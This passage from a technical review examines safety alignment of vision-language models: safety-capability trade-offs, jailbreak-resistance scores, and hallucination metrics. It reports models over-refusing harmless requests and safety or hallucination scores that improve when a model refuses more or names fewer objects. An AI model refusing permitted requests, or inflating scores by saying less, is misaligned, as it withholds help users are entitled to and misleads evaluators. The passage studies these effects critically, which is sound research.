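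The scores for misguided mistakes are less reliable. All eight methods scored 8 to 13 points below the base model, even though they work in very different ways. ECSO replaces an answer only if it judges the answer harmful, yet it lost 10 points. On questions about deceptive pictures, the one task in this group with separate results, ECSO and ETA scored higher than the base model (61.2 and 61.4 against 60.0). These drops may mean that the team tested the base model under slightly different conditions. If so, the only good evidence that RLAIF-V reduced truthfulness is its loss of 3.6 points on inherent deficiency.

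The three inference-time methods lowered that score by 1.4 to 3.0 points, training on the two safety datasets lowered it by about 6, and the robust encoders lowered it by more than 8. Zhang and colleagues attribute the encoders' loss to a known trade-off, in which an encoder that ignores small changes to an image also passes on less detail. ECSO and ETA lowered the score less, but they also gave weaker protection because both depend on the base model's ability to recognise harm and write a safe reply.

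### How much safety data, and what to mix with it

Zhang and colleagues next fine-tuned the model on 200, 1,000 or 5,000 of the preferred answers in SPA-VL, together with general examples from LLaVA-1.5's original training data. With more safety data, the model refused more jailbreaks and its overall trust score rose, but its truthfulness fell. They recommend a moderate amount of safety data. But the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the kind of data from the effect of the amount of training. If each version had the same 5,000 general examples and made three passes over its data, the largest set led to almost twice as many weight updates as the smallest.

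The next experiment kept the roughly 2,000 safety examples from VLGuard and varied the number of general examples.

| General examples added | Reasoning about images | Deceptive pictures | Avoiding toxic content | Multimodal jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no safety training | 61.27 | 60.04 | 51.89 | 22.41 |
| 0 | 50.79 | 51.94 | 85.62 | 100.00 |
| 2,000 | 56.61 | 58.62 | 85.99 | 99.90 |
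| 5,000 | 57.64 | 58.65 | 82.58 | 99.63 |
| 8,000 | 59.10 | 57.42 | 84.63 | 99.90 |
| 10,000 | 58.25 | 56.49 | 84.85 | 99.80 |
| 15,000 | 58.03 | 59.38 | 83.96 | 99.80 |

Alignment training without general examples lowered the model's reasoning score by 10.5 points. Adding 2,000 general examples recovered more than half of that loss and about four fifths of the loss on deceptive pictures. With more examples, both scores fluctuated by a few points without a clear trend, and neither returned to the base model's level. The general data barely reduced safety, and the model still scored above 99 on multimodal jailbreaking with 15,000 general examples. Developers therefore have little reason to leave general data out, though adding more of the same kind soon stops helping.

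### Written reasoning, and DPO against supervised training

The form of the safety examples also affects how much capability is lost. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write a chain of reasoning for each VLGuard example, placed it before the unchanged answer, and trained on these examples without any general data. The model scored 55.0 on reasoning about images and 70.0 on basic perception, compared with 50.8 and 66.1 after training on the direct answers. Its scores on the three jailbreaking tasks stayed between 98.75 and 99.75.

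Adding written reasoning recovered about 40% of the loss on reasoning tasks, and adding 2,000 general examples recovered somewhat more. The written reasoning may help because it describes the image. In one example that ends in a refusal, it gives the title and subtitle of a book in the picture before discussing the risks of sharing it. The model therefore practises reading the image while it learns to refuse, whereas a stock apology does not require it to read the image.

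The team also compared supervised training on SPA-VL's preferred answers with DPO on the full preference pairs. DPO made the model much safer, raising its multimodal jailbreaking score to 77.9, compared with 51.1 under supervised training. The DPO model also protected personal details from earlier in a conversation 100% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the supervised model.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that DPO also preserves usefulness better, but the evidence is mixed. DPO scored higher than the supervised version on basic perception (73.0 against 71.1) and on a set of questions with guiding instructions (14.0 against 6.8). It scored lower on reasoning about images (52.9 against 54.7), where both versions were well below the base model's 61.3. The comparison is also uneven, because the DPO model was an existing release while the team trained the supervised version itself, with one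 pass over the data and a low learning rate.

### RESA

Based on these results, the team developed Reasoning-Enhanced Safety Alignment (RESA). It fine-tunes LLaVA-1.5-7B on the VLGuard examples with written reasoning, either alone or with 10,000 general examples in the same format. A variant, RESA-R, then replaces the image encoder with FARECLIP.

| Version | Average | Inherent deficiency | Adversarial attacks | Jailbreaking |
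|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.45 | 54.06 | 28.45 | 37.37 |
| VLGuard | 67.40 | 47.95 | 34.44 | 97.63 |
| RESA, safety data only | 65.25 | 44.69 | 33.81 | 99.14 |
| RESA, with general data | 66.29 | 54.45 | 36.14 | 98.66 |
| RESA-R, safety data only | 69.66 | 41.73 | 76.04 | 98.97 |
| RESA-R, with general data | 68.00 | 45.23 | 75.96 | 97.68 |

Zhang and colleagues present the version that scored 69.66 as the best open model on their benchmark, but it is also the least capable in the table, scoring 12 points below the base model on inherent deficiency. Only RESA with general data kept the base model's capability. It is probably a better model than plain VLGuard for most uses, since its average trust score is about one point lower but its inherent deficiency score is 6.5 points higher.

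RESA-R scores better on average because the encoder adds about 40 points on adversarial attacks, one of the ten parts, and this outweighs smaller losses on several others. With general data, replacing the encoder lowered the inherent deficiency score by 9.2 points, nearly all of the 9.8 points that the general data had added.

RESA's general examples come from the training data of LLaVA-NeXT, a newer model, with reasoning written by GPT-4o. They could therefore have taught the model being trained something new as well as preserved what it knew. A version trained on the same general data without the safety data would show how much capability the safety training itself removed, but the paper does not report one.

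### MM-RLHF and gains on both sides

*MM-RLHF* is the main evidence that alignment training can improve both kinds of score at once. Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the MultiTrust-X team, asked whether training on human preferences could make a model better in general. They grouped 10 million examples by image similarity and drew about 30,000 questions from across the groups. Only 1,999 of the questions concern safety. The rest ask for descriptions, short answers, multiple-choice answers or accounts of videos, on subjects including charts, mathematics and text in images.

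Large models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-VL-72B generated the answers. Over two months, more than 50 annotators scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, and then ranked the answers to each question. If all the answers were poor, the annotators wrote a correct one. If all were equally good, they added deliberate errors to create a worse one. The rankings produced more than 120,000 comparison pairs.

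The training method, MM-DPO, gives clearer comparisons more influence. A separate reward model scores both answers in a pair, and the difference $\delta$ sets the constant $\beta$ in the DPO loss:

$$\beta(\delta)=\beta_0\left(1+w\left(1-e^{-k\delta}\right)\right).$$

With the default values $\beta_0=0.1$ and $w=k=0.5$, a pair with no difference in reward has $\beta=0.1$. A difference of 2 gives about 0.13, and $\beta$ never exceeds 0.15. At the start of training, a pair's effect on the model's weights is proportional to $\beta$, so the clearest pairs count up to 50% more than the least clear ones. The team also added a term that trains the model to reproduce the preferred answer, and tuned this term's coefficient and the learning rate. If they tuned on the benchmarks used in the final evaluation, the reported gains are somewhat too high.

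The evaluation covered 27 benchmarks. The table shows selected results for the largest of the three models, LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

| Area | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | LLaVA-Bench | 90.7 | 97.9 |
| Conversation | WildVision, win rate against other models | 15.2% | 37.2% |
| General knowledge | MMStar | 61.8 | 62.6 |
| General knowledge | MMBench, Chinese version | 80.5 | 80.7 |
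| Text reading | OCRBench | 62.3 | 69.3 |
| Mathematics | MathVerse | 16.4 | 18.5 |
| High-resolution images | MME-RealWorld | 48.4 | 47.0 |
| Hallucination | MMHal-Bench, mean score | 3.22 | 4.08 |
| Hallucination | MMHal-Bench, answers with hallucination | 38.54% | 38.54% |
| Safety | Mean of six measures of unsafe behaviour | 40.2% | 13.9% |

Of the 22 accuracy results on general tasks, 15 changed by less than one point after alignment training, six rose by more and one fell by more. The median change was a gain of 0.3 points. All three high-resolution results fell, by 0.6 to 1.4 points, and they also fell for the smaller, 0.5-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision model. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of progress on these tests to the small number of high-resolution images in their data.

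The third model, a 1-billion-parameter InternVL2, gained 13.2 points on MMBench but only 3.2 on MMStar. Both are multiple-choice tests, so a difference this large suggests the model learned the answer format as well as new skills. The training data contain 2,125 multiple-choice questions.

The hallucination results are weaker than the mean MMHal-Bench score suggests. The number of answers containing a hallucination stayed at 37 out of 96 after training. The mean rose by 0.86 points on the six-point scale because the judge gave higher marks to answers that stayed on the same side of the hallucination threshold. The judge's marks depend on informativeness as well as truth, so fuller answers could explain the rise. GPT-4o judged both this benchmark and the conversation tests, and it had also written some of the answers the model learned from, so some of the improvement may be a style that GPT-4o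 scores highly. The share of COCO captions with an invented object, which is measured without a judge, fell only modestly, from 44.0% to 41.7%.

The safety result has a similar weakness, because two of the six measures behind the 40.2% figure come from VLGuard, which also supplied training data. These two show the largest improvements. Without them, unsafe behaviour falls from 25.2% to 12.1%, a reduction of about half instead of two thirds. Targeted adversarial attacks became slightly more successful (from 37% to 40%), and the model recognised risks in images less often (from 82% to 76%).

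MM-RLHF shows that alignment can leave broad capability intact, at least in models of up to 7 billion parameters. It is less clear whether preference training itself improves capability, because the preferred answers came from much stronger models or from people. In a separate experiment, the team had LLaVA-OneVision-7B write eight answers to each question and ranked those. Training on these answers worked far less well than training on other models' answers ranked by people. On hard multiple-choice questions, the model sometimes gave the same wrong answer all eight times, so there was no better answer to prefer. Some of the capability gains in MM-RLHF therefore probably come from knowledge copied from stronger models.

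### Taking the general examples out

Another way to see what general data contributes is to remove it from a method that works. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* does this for Intent-Privilege OPSD, a method for requests that look harmless until one considers the image. The training uses two copies of Qwen3-VL-4B. One copy, the teacher, stays frozen and sees a note on what the image and request do and do not establish about the user's aim. The other copy, the student, sees only the image and the request. The student writes an answer, and the training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's:

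$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q_t\,\|\,p_t\right).$$

Here $L$ is the length of the answer in tokens, $q_t$ and $p_t$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token $t$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. After training, the student responds without the note.

The method uses 1,447 safety prompts and 2,500 ordinary dialogues. On the dialogues, the student simply learns to reproduce a reference answer. A normal training step combines eight safety prompts with two dialogues, so the dialogues carry 20% of the weight.

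| Version of Qwen3-VL-4B | MMStar | MME-RealWorld | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.0 | 32.0 | 53.3 |
| Intent-Privilege OPSD | 62.3 | 39.0 | 54.5 |
| Without the general dialogues | 52.4 | 33.7 | 46.1 |

Removing the dialogues lowered the aggregate from 54.5 to 46.1. Joint Success, the share of answers that are both safe and helpful, fell by only about one point on average across five groups of safety tests. The safety tests alone, even those that require answers to be helpful, would not have revealed the loss.

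The aggregate figures match an average that counts MMStar twice. The full method scores higher than the base model on this average only because a 7-point gain on MME-RealWorld outweighs a small loss on MMStar.

In a repeat of the experiment on a LLaVA model, the aggregate score was 33.9 for the base model, 33.6 for the full method and 27.3 without the dialogues. This supports the Qwen result only weakly. The separate LLaVA scores are all whole numbers, as they would be if each test had 100 questions, and the paper's records include tests of that size. If so, a difference of 6 or 7 points could be due to chance. The MMStar score without the dialogues was 27, close to the 25 expected from guessing.

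### The same safety data on different models

VLGuard appears in enough comparisons to show its effect on different models. *DREAM* (Liu, Guo et al., 2025) tested it on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the DuoAlign study (Wang et al.) tested it on three 2026 models. The table combines their results with those from MultiTrust-X and the Intent-Privilege OPSD experiments. The last three rows are averages over five benchmarks with the model's reasoning mode on.

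| Model | Test | Before | After VLGuard | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MME perception | 1,510.7 | 1,497.2 | −1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMBench | 64.3 | 63.6 | −1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MM-Vet | 30.5 | 27.7 | −9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Inherent deficiency (MultiTrust-X) | 54.1 | 48.0 | −11% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | MMStar | 64.0 | 47.2 | −26% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | MME-RealWorld | 32.0 | 25.1 | −22% |
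| Qwen3.5-4B | Five benchmarks | 80.3 | 69.0 | −14% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Five benchmarks | 82.5 | 74.3 | −10% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Five benchmarks | 68.8 | 63.8 | −7% |

With reasoning off, the three newest models each lost 7.2 to 8.1 points from their separate baselines. Losses across all the DuoAlign tests ranged from 5.0 to 11.3 points. In *DREAM*, LLaVA-1.5's losses on MME and MMBench were close to zero.

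Newer models may well be more fragile, because their developers have already trained them extensively after pre-training, and a few thousand simple examples can undo some of that work. Another possible explanation is that the general examples in VLGuard's usual recipe come from LLaVA-1.5's own training data. LLaVA-1.5 therefore only reviews what it has already learned, whereas a 2026 model learns to imitate a weaker predecessor's answers.

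But the base model can't be the only cause, because results for the same model also vary. In *GuardAlign*, by Zhu and colleagues, VLGuard training after instruction tuning lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's MME perception score by 85 points, over six times the loss in *DREAM*. The model, dataset and benchmark were the same, so the difference must come from the training settings or the way each team ran the test. A loss reported for "VLGuard" therefore reflects one team's setup and is weak evidence about the dataset in general.

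### Answer format and the model's own answers

*DREAM* is a cleaner test of what safety answers should look like, because it pairs VLGuard's prompts with new answers. A teacher model first lists the risks in the text and the image separately, noting the source, category and content of each. It then writes an answer that explains the risks and still helps where it can. The student model trains on these answers, then goes through several rounds of DPO on its own answers, which the teacher scores for how many of the listed risks they mention and for overall quality.

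On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this raised MM-Vet from 30.5 to 31.2, whereas VLGuard's original answers had lowered it to 27.7. MMBench also rose slightly, and MME fell by 9 points from 1,511. The prompts were the same, so training on dangerous requests does not inevitably lower MM-Vet. This comparison does not separate the effect of the new answers from that of the DPO rounds, but an ablation partly does. On SIUO, a set of requests that are risky only when combined with the image, the share of helpful answers fell from 82.6% to 70.7% after the supervised stage and recovered to 79.0% after DPO.

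The DuoAlign tests also suggest that the capability loss depends on whether the model answers with reasoning on or off. TiS, a method that teaches models to reason about safety before answering, lowered the three models' scores by 6.1 to 7.1 points with reasoning on but only 1.0 to 2.1 with it off. MIRage, another fine-tuning method, lowered them by 0.3 to 0.9 points with reasoning on and 3.0 to 6.2 with it off. Testing only one mode would therefore have given the wrong ranking of the two methods for the other mode.

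VLGuard, TiS and MIRage all made the models reason much less, which could explain the loss of capability. This explanation doesn't fit MIRage, however, which barely reduced capability in the mode that uses reasoning. Wang and colleagues measured reasoning length on harmless requests that looked suspicious, so the models may have reasoned at normal length on the capability tests.

Training on a model's own answers may also limit the loss of capability, because it changes the model's usual behaviour less, but the results as a whole do not support this as a general rule. DuoAlign and SafeGRPO, an earlier reinforcement learning method, both train this way, and neither changed a capability average by more than 1.2 points. Intent-Privilege OPSD does too, but it fell 7 points below the base model when the team removed the general dialogues. MM-RLHF trains on other models' answers and lost almost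 nothing.

DuoAlign and MM-RLHF both use training data that cover ordinary tasks. DuoAlign's 4,000 examples include 1,500 harmless requests, 700 visual mathematics problems and 300 general instructions. The general instructions carry no reward, only a penalty for drifting from the base model that is five times as strong as on the other examples. Wang and colleagues' main ablations vary the rewards and the link between the two modes but keep this mixture. The capability score stayed between 79.0 and 79.9 in every version, so the rewards and the link are unlikely to be what protects capability.

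Missing general data is therefore the best-supported cause of capability loss. It is the only cause that two teams have tested by changing the general data while keeping the safety data fixed, and both found a large effect. It doesn't explain all of the loss, since LLaVA-1.5 stayed below its base level even with 15,000 general examples.

### When a refusal looks like lost capability

A capability score can fall because the model no longer knows the answers or because it declines to give them. Liu and colleagues suggest that refusals explain VLGuard's loss on MM-Vet, because many of the benchmark's instructions resemble those that VLGuard teaches the model to reject. This is plausible, since the base model averages 30.5 on the 218 questions, and refusing about 20 questions of average difficulty would produce the whole 2.8-point drop.

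Refusals are a less plausible explanation for the 17 points that Qwen3-VL-4B lost on MMStar after VLGuard training, because the prompts ask only for the letter of an option. The model could still have refused or ignored the instruction, and a scorer would have marked either response wrong. The remedy depends on whether the model refused or lost knowledge. Harmless examples that resemble dangerous ones can teach a model to stop refusing, while lost knowledge calls for more general data or a smaller change to the weights. Counting refusals and unreadable answers separately on each capability benchmark would distinguish refusals from lost knowledge, and requires no new test runs if the team kept the model's outputs.

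## When scores improve because the model says less or refuses more

A refusal on a capability test can be mistaken for lost knowledge. Trustworthiness scores can also mislead, because they may improve when a model names fewer objects or refuses more requests, even if it is no better at interpreting images or judging risks.

### One photograph, four captions

Suppose a photograph shows a man at breakfast, and its labels list six objects: person, dining table, chair, bowl, cup and spoon. The model detects eight. From most to least certain, they are person, dining table, chair, bowl, cup, knife, spoon and bottle. The photograph contains no knife or bottle.

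| Objects the caption names | $\mathrm{CHAIR}_I$ | Recall | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 2/8 = 25% | 6/6 = 100% | 0.86 |
| The six the model is surest of | 1/6 = 17% | 5/6 = 83% | 0.83 |
| The four the model is surest of | 0/4 = 0% | 4/6 = 67% | 0.80 |
| The six that are really there | 0/6 = 0% | 6/6 = 100% | 1.00 |

The first three captions come from the same estimates of which objects are in the image and differ only in how soon the model stops listing them. The last caption requires better perception, because the model has to leave out the knife and keep the spoon, to which it had assigned a lower probability.

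CHAIR rewards leaving out objects that are probably there. If a caption names $n$ objects and $h$ of them are wrong on average, dropping one that has probability $q$ of being wrong changes the expected rate from $h/n$ to $(h-q)/(n-1)$. This is an improvement whenever

$$q>\frac{h}{n}.$$

At a rate of 25%, the score improves if the model leaves out an object to which it assigns a 70% probability. At a rate of 10%, the score improves even if the model leaves out an object to which it assigns an 85% probability. The incentive to leave objects out therefore grows as the score improves.

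### Six inference-time methods

Fazli and colleagues examined whether published methods reduce hallucination in this way. They had the models describe 500 images from COCO and 1,004 from AMBER, then measured how many of the objects in each image the descriptions mentioned, and how often they mentioned objects that were not in the image. VCD and M3ID are contrastive decoding methods, AGLA and CAAC adjust attention, and CEI and AFTER edit hidden states. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5, with $F_1$ calculated from $\mathrm{CHAIR}_I$ and recall.

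| LLaVA-1.5-7B | $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ | $\mathrm{CHAIR}_I$ | Recall | $F_1$ | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 46.6 | 14.8 | 79.6 | 82.3 | 31.3 | 48.7 |
| VCD | 53.8 | 16.0 | 80.0 | 82.0 | 44.0 | 51.0 |
| M3ID | 56.2 | 15.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 | 43.5 | 56.9 |
| AGLA | 55.2 | 14.7 | 78.2 | 81.6 | 36.7 | 51.0 |
| CAAC | 38.2 | 12.1 | 74.4 | 80.6 | 23.0 | 48.3 |
| CEI | 31.0 | 9.5 | 68.6 | 78.0 | 25.7 | 47.3 |
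| AFTER | 39.6 | 10.5 | 76.5 | 82.5 | 30.3 | 51.4 |

Only CAAC, CEI and AFTER reduced the share of COCO captions with an invented object, and all three lowered recall. CEI reduced it the most but lost 11 points of recall, so its $F_1$ fell by more than four points. VCD and M3ID helped the model find more objects but also made it invent more, and they increased hallucination on all three models in the study.

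For LLaVA-NeXT, hallucination and informativeness rose and fell together across methods, with a correlation of 0.73 between $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ and recall and 0.70 between AMBER's Hal and Cover. Fazli and colleagues call this pattern "risk suppression". Each correlation comes from only seven points (the unmodified model and six methods), so the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from about −0.05 to 0.96. The CHAIR correlations calculated from the full results are 0.90 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.79 for InstructBLIP, so chance is an unlikely explanation on COCO. The AMBER correlations for these two models are 0.77 and 0.20, so the pattern nearly disappears for InstructBLIP on that benchmark.

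Some individual methods also lowered hallucination scores with little or no loss of recall or coverage. On LLaVA-NeXT, CAAC lowered $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ from 33.0 to 30.0 while recall barely changed (64.7 to 64.8). On LLaVA-1.5, it cut AMBER's Hal by about a quarter and lost only 0.4 points of Cover. AFTER improved both AMBER measures on LLaVA-1.5, but this is weaker evidence because its setup used AMBER data. Saying less is a common way to lower a hallucination score, but it doesn't explain every improvement. CAAC and CEI are earlier methods by Fazli and other members of the team, so the study is not an independent comparison.

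The capability results on MMStar were inconsistent. With AGLA, LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 19.6 to 26.0 in mathematics but fell from 25.2 to 14.8 in science and technology. Guessing would give about 25, and changes around or below that level reveal little about a model's knowledge. AGLA's code also samples tokens by default, while the unmodified model always chose the most probable one, so some of the change may come from the sampling.

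The average score across MMStar's six categories fell in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and method, by at most 3.7 points. Fine-grained perception declined most consistently, in 14 of the 18. Greater caution doesn't obviously explain these losses, because a model can't improve a multiple-choice answer by saying less. VCD, for instance, lowered InstructBLIP's score by 3.5 points even though it made that model's captions slightly longer and less accurate. The MMStar losses are better interpreted as a separate side effect of interfering with decoding.

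The study has other limits, most of which Fazli and colleagues acknowledge. The three models are old and small, the six methods ran with default settings even on models they were not designed for, and none of the methods involves training.

### Preference training and caption length

*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) examines four preference-trained models, all of which invented fewer objects than the base model. Their recall also fell, from 80.5 for the base model to between 65.1 and 76.2. Stopping the base model's captions earlier reproduced much of the reduction in invented objects. None of the four models showed a significant gain in object-level $F_1$ on the CHAIR test.

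The trained models' captions stayed long but named fewer kinds of objects. At equal recall, they were 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as the base model's shortened captions. The breakfast caption could similarly become "A man sits on a chair at a dining table with a bowl before him, relaxed and unhurried in the soft morning light," which is a full sentence but names only the four safest objects.

Researchers nevertheless use response length to show that a method doesn't make the model say less. *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (2026) reports that its method, DARES, shortened AMBER captions by only 1.6%, from 75.6 to 74.5 words. *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (2026) makes the same argument for INFUSE, which reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's responses with hallucinated objects on Object HalBench from 46.3% to 5.1%. Unchanged length rules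 out truncated answers but not vaguer ones. In the tests by Fazli and colleagues, AGLA left the average length of LLaVA-NeXT's captions at 173 tokens while recall fell from 64.7 to 59.4. Another method, AFTER, made the captions 25% longer, and recall still fell. The INFUSE paper also measures object recall, which is a more relevant check than length.

### Rewarding correct details

If a score that counts only errors encourages silence, training can reward correct details as well. Long and colleagues designed SCAPO to do this after seeing their model's descriptions shrink under a reward that only penalised hallucination. They split each description into short clauses and reward each clause separately:

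$$r=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if it names an object that is not in the image,}\\ -0.1 & \text{if it names no object,}\\ 1 & \text{if it names a correct object for the first time,}\\ 0 & \text{if it only repeats correct objects.}\end{cases}$$

A clause that names one new object, which is present with probability $p$, has an expected reward of $p-(1-p)=2p-1$. Naming the object therefore raises the expected reward if the model is more than 50% sure of it. This threshold stays at 50% however few errors the model makes, whereas CHAIR's threshold rises as the model makes fewer errors. The 0.1 penalty discourages clauses such as "in the soft morning light".

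This reward requires complete labels, because a correctly mentioned object missing from the labels would earn nothing. Long and colleagues had a model mark each of 160 kinds of object as present or absent in 5,000 COCO images. They checked 30 images per label by hand and refined the instructions until a new sample contained no errors. The resulting labels cover 5.1 objects per response, compared with 2.7 for the original COCO labels.

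| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Hallucination rate | Annotated objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| COCO images, original labels | 15.1% → 13.4% | 64.3% → 73.7% |
| COCO images, new labels | 11.8% → 9.4% | 50.5% → 69.6% |
| AMBER | 4.9% → 4.8% | 64.0% → 73.2% |

SCAPO improved both measures in all three tests, so a model can hallucinate less without saying less. However, most of the gain was in coverage, and the AMBER hallucination rate barely changed. The results are therefore stronger evidence that training can make a model more informative without adding errors than that training can remove many errors.

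Three other reinforcement learning methods used the same labels but gave each response a single overall reward. On AMBER, their harmonic means of accuracy and coverage were between 61.1 and 69.9, below the base model's 76.5, while SCAPO reached 82.8. In a test that counts every statement, not only listed objects, the base model's detailed descriptions contained 41.6 facts on average. DAPO, one of the three other methods, reduced this to 24.3, while SCAPO kept it near the original level. SCAPO covered more of the listed objects without stating more facts, so it may have replaced some other details with objects that earn a reward.

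SCAPO also preserved the model's general capability. Its score on AMBER's yes/no questions rose from 83.9% to 87.4%, but training accounts for less of this gain than it seems, because the unmodified model already scored 86.9% when allowed to write a description before answering.

### Refusal in place of judgement

A refusal can't be counted as a harmful answer in a safety test, just as an object left out of a caption can't be counted as a hallucination. Zhang and colleagues showed the effect in MultiTrust-X by training LLaVA-1.5-7B once on VLGuard's answers, which are mostly refusals, and once on an equal number of preferred answers from SPA-VL, fewer of which are outright refusals. Both versions used the same settings and the same 5,000 general examples.

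| Task (higher is better) | VLGuard data | SPA-VL data |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing jailbreaks typed inside an image | 99.50 | 91.00 |
| Resisting multimodal jailbreaks | 99.63 | 57.50 |
| Protecting private details visible in an image | 82.82 | 14.11 |
| Identifying the risk in an image | 67.26 | 76.75 |

The VLGuard model did better than the SPA-VL model on every task except risk identification, which asks the model to say what is dangerous in a picture. It often began those answers with "I'm sorry", although a cautious model should explain the danger. An attack success rate would have measured only its near-perfect resistance to attacks. Still, the SPA-VL model is not clearly better overall, because it disclosed far more private information and failed many of the jailbreak tests.

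*CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on requests that they can judge correctly only by combining text and image. In the safety part, text and image look harmless separately but express a harmful intent together. In the over-refusal part, the text looks alarming but the image makes it harmless, as when violent language refers to a game. Safer models tended to refuse harmless requests more often. Qwen3-VL-8B had the highest safety score (70.3) and the lowest score for answering harmless requests (63.1). Ovis2.5-9B had the lowest safety score (36.2) but answered harmless requests best among the open models (90.0).

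The trade-off is less general than these two examples suggest. The correlation between the two scores is −0.30 across all 16 models and −0.66 across the 13 open ones, but only −0.12 across the open models without the standard 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL. A model can do well on both, as Gemini 3 Pro did with the second-highest safety score (66.6) and the highest score on harmless requests (93.4).

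Comparing versions of Qwen3-VL avoids many of the differences between model families. The 8B reasoning version scored 23.8 points higher than the standard one on harmless requests but 11.4 points lower on safety, and the 4B pair differed in the same directions. Within this family, the versions that answered more harmless requests also answered more requests they should have refused.

### Tests of over-refusal

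*Safe in Its Own Words* (Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) measured over-refusal with MOSSBench and MMSafetyAware, two sets of harmless requests that look suspicious. In one example, the model sees people playing basketball and must say whether the sentence "Shoot!!" is safe. A model trained with TiS, the method that teaches reasoning about safety, recognised the sporting context but refused to answer because the word could also be violent.

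The table shows results for the reasoning model R1-OneVision. SGSA is the team's method, in which the base model writes its own safety examples under guidance. Attack success is averaged over two tests and capability over five.

| R1-OneVision | Attack success | General capability | MOSSBench refusals | MMSafetyAware refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 60.3% | 63.1 | 3.3% | 63.5% |
| VLGuard | 0.2% | 66.0 | 76.8% | 93.5% |
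| TiS | 1.3% | 58.2 | 56.0% | 82.9% |
| SGSA | 2.6% | 62.6 | 48.3% | 69.2% |

A paper that reported only attack success and capability would present VLGuard as the best method on both, even though it also refuses far more harmless requests than any other method.

VLGuard's capability gain comes entirely from one benchmark, VizWizVQA, where the score rose from 43.6 to 62.4. The average over the other four benchmarks fell from 68.0 to 66.9. VizWizVQA uses questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, and the correct answer to many of these questions is that the photograph does not show enough to tell. A model that has learned to decline may score higher on such questions, so refusal may have improved the capability score too.

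Over-refusal rates from different tests are not interchangeable. The unmodified model refused 3.3% of the harmless requests in MOSSBench but 63.5% of those in MMSafetyAware.

### Answers that are both safe and helpful

Requests in SIUO are risky only in combination with the image, and a bare refusal is often a poor reply. SIUO therefore suits a joint measure that counts only answers that are both safe and helpful. In one example, a user asks how to invite a friend to play a piano duet with both hands, and the photograph suggests that the friend may not be able to use both. A good answer takes this into account and helps with a considerate invitation.

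*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* uses this measure to test its method, SRT, which adds one fixed vector to the model's internal state. The vector starts as the average difference between the model's states on harmful text requests, which it refuses, and its states on risky text-image combinations, which it fails to refuse. The team then adjusts the vector to have little effect on ordinary questions.

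| Model | Unsafe answers on SIUO | Answers both safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.7% → 19.8% | 38.2% → 69.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 54.5% → 24.7% | 41.3% → 69.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.9% → 23.4% | 33.7% → 61.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 59.9% → 20.1% | 38.9% → 65.1% |

SRT raised the joint rate, the share of answers that were both safe and helpful, by 26 to 32 points, so most of the new safe answers must also have been helpful. Replacing unsafe answers with empty refusals would have lowered the unsafe rate without raising the joint rate. However, the unmodified Gemma-3-12B is reported as giving safe answers 31.1% of the time but answers that were both safe and helpful 33.7% of the time, which is impossible if both figures come from the same set of verdicts. The discrepancy amounts to only a few answers and does not change the overall result.

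The joint rate covers only risky prompts, so the paper relies on capability scores to check for needless refusals. However, the team used all 217 of its MM-Vet items as the ordinary questions when it adjusted the vector, then used MM-Vet again as a capability test. Qwen3-VL-8B's rise from 64.4 to 65.0 on MM-Vet is therefore weak evidence that the model does not refuse needlessly. Its nearly unchanged MME score (2,390 before, 2,389 after) is better evidence, but MME's yes/no questions give a model few reasons to refuse.

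In *Pragma-VL*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately on the same prompts, in both training and evaluation. For training, GPT-4o gives each sample answer a score for each quality and sets weights for the two scores, giving safety more weight when the request calls for it. For evaluation, the researchers compare each trained model's answers with the base model's, and a win rate of 50% means no difference.

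In this evaluation, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on the MM-RLHF data won only 20.2% of the comparisons on helpfulness and 32.9% of those on harmlessness, although its attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench had fallen from 48.8% to 35.6%. Separate win rates can reveal a loss of this kind, but unlike SIUO's joint rate, they don't show how many answers have both qualities.

### When saying less is the better choice

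A model that declines more often is not always worse. *CSR-Bench* includes questions that cannot be answered from the image, such as whether two sculptures are made of metal or wood when the photograph doesn't show it. It also asks models to judge people by appearance alone, for example on their suitability for a job. Models should decline both. Even Gemini 3 Pro declined only 38.9% of the unanswerable questions and 37.8% of the requests to judge people. The 8B reasoning version of Qwen3-VL was much better than the standard version at answering harmless requests, but it declined to judge people in only 12.7% of cases, compared with 38.6% for the standard version. A test of over-refusal alone would favour the reasoning version, even though it answers too readily.

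The best level of caution depends on what an error costs. Suppose each correct object in a caption is worth 1 and each invented object costs $c$. The value of a caption is then

$$V=\text{correct objects}-c\times\text{invented objects}.$$

The LLaVA-1.5 results from Fazli and colleagues allow estimates of both quantities. Recall gives the number of correct objects per 100 annotated ones, and combining recall with $\mathrm{CHAIR}_I$ gives the approximate number of invented ones.

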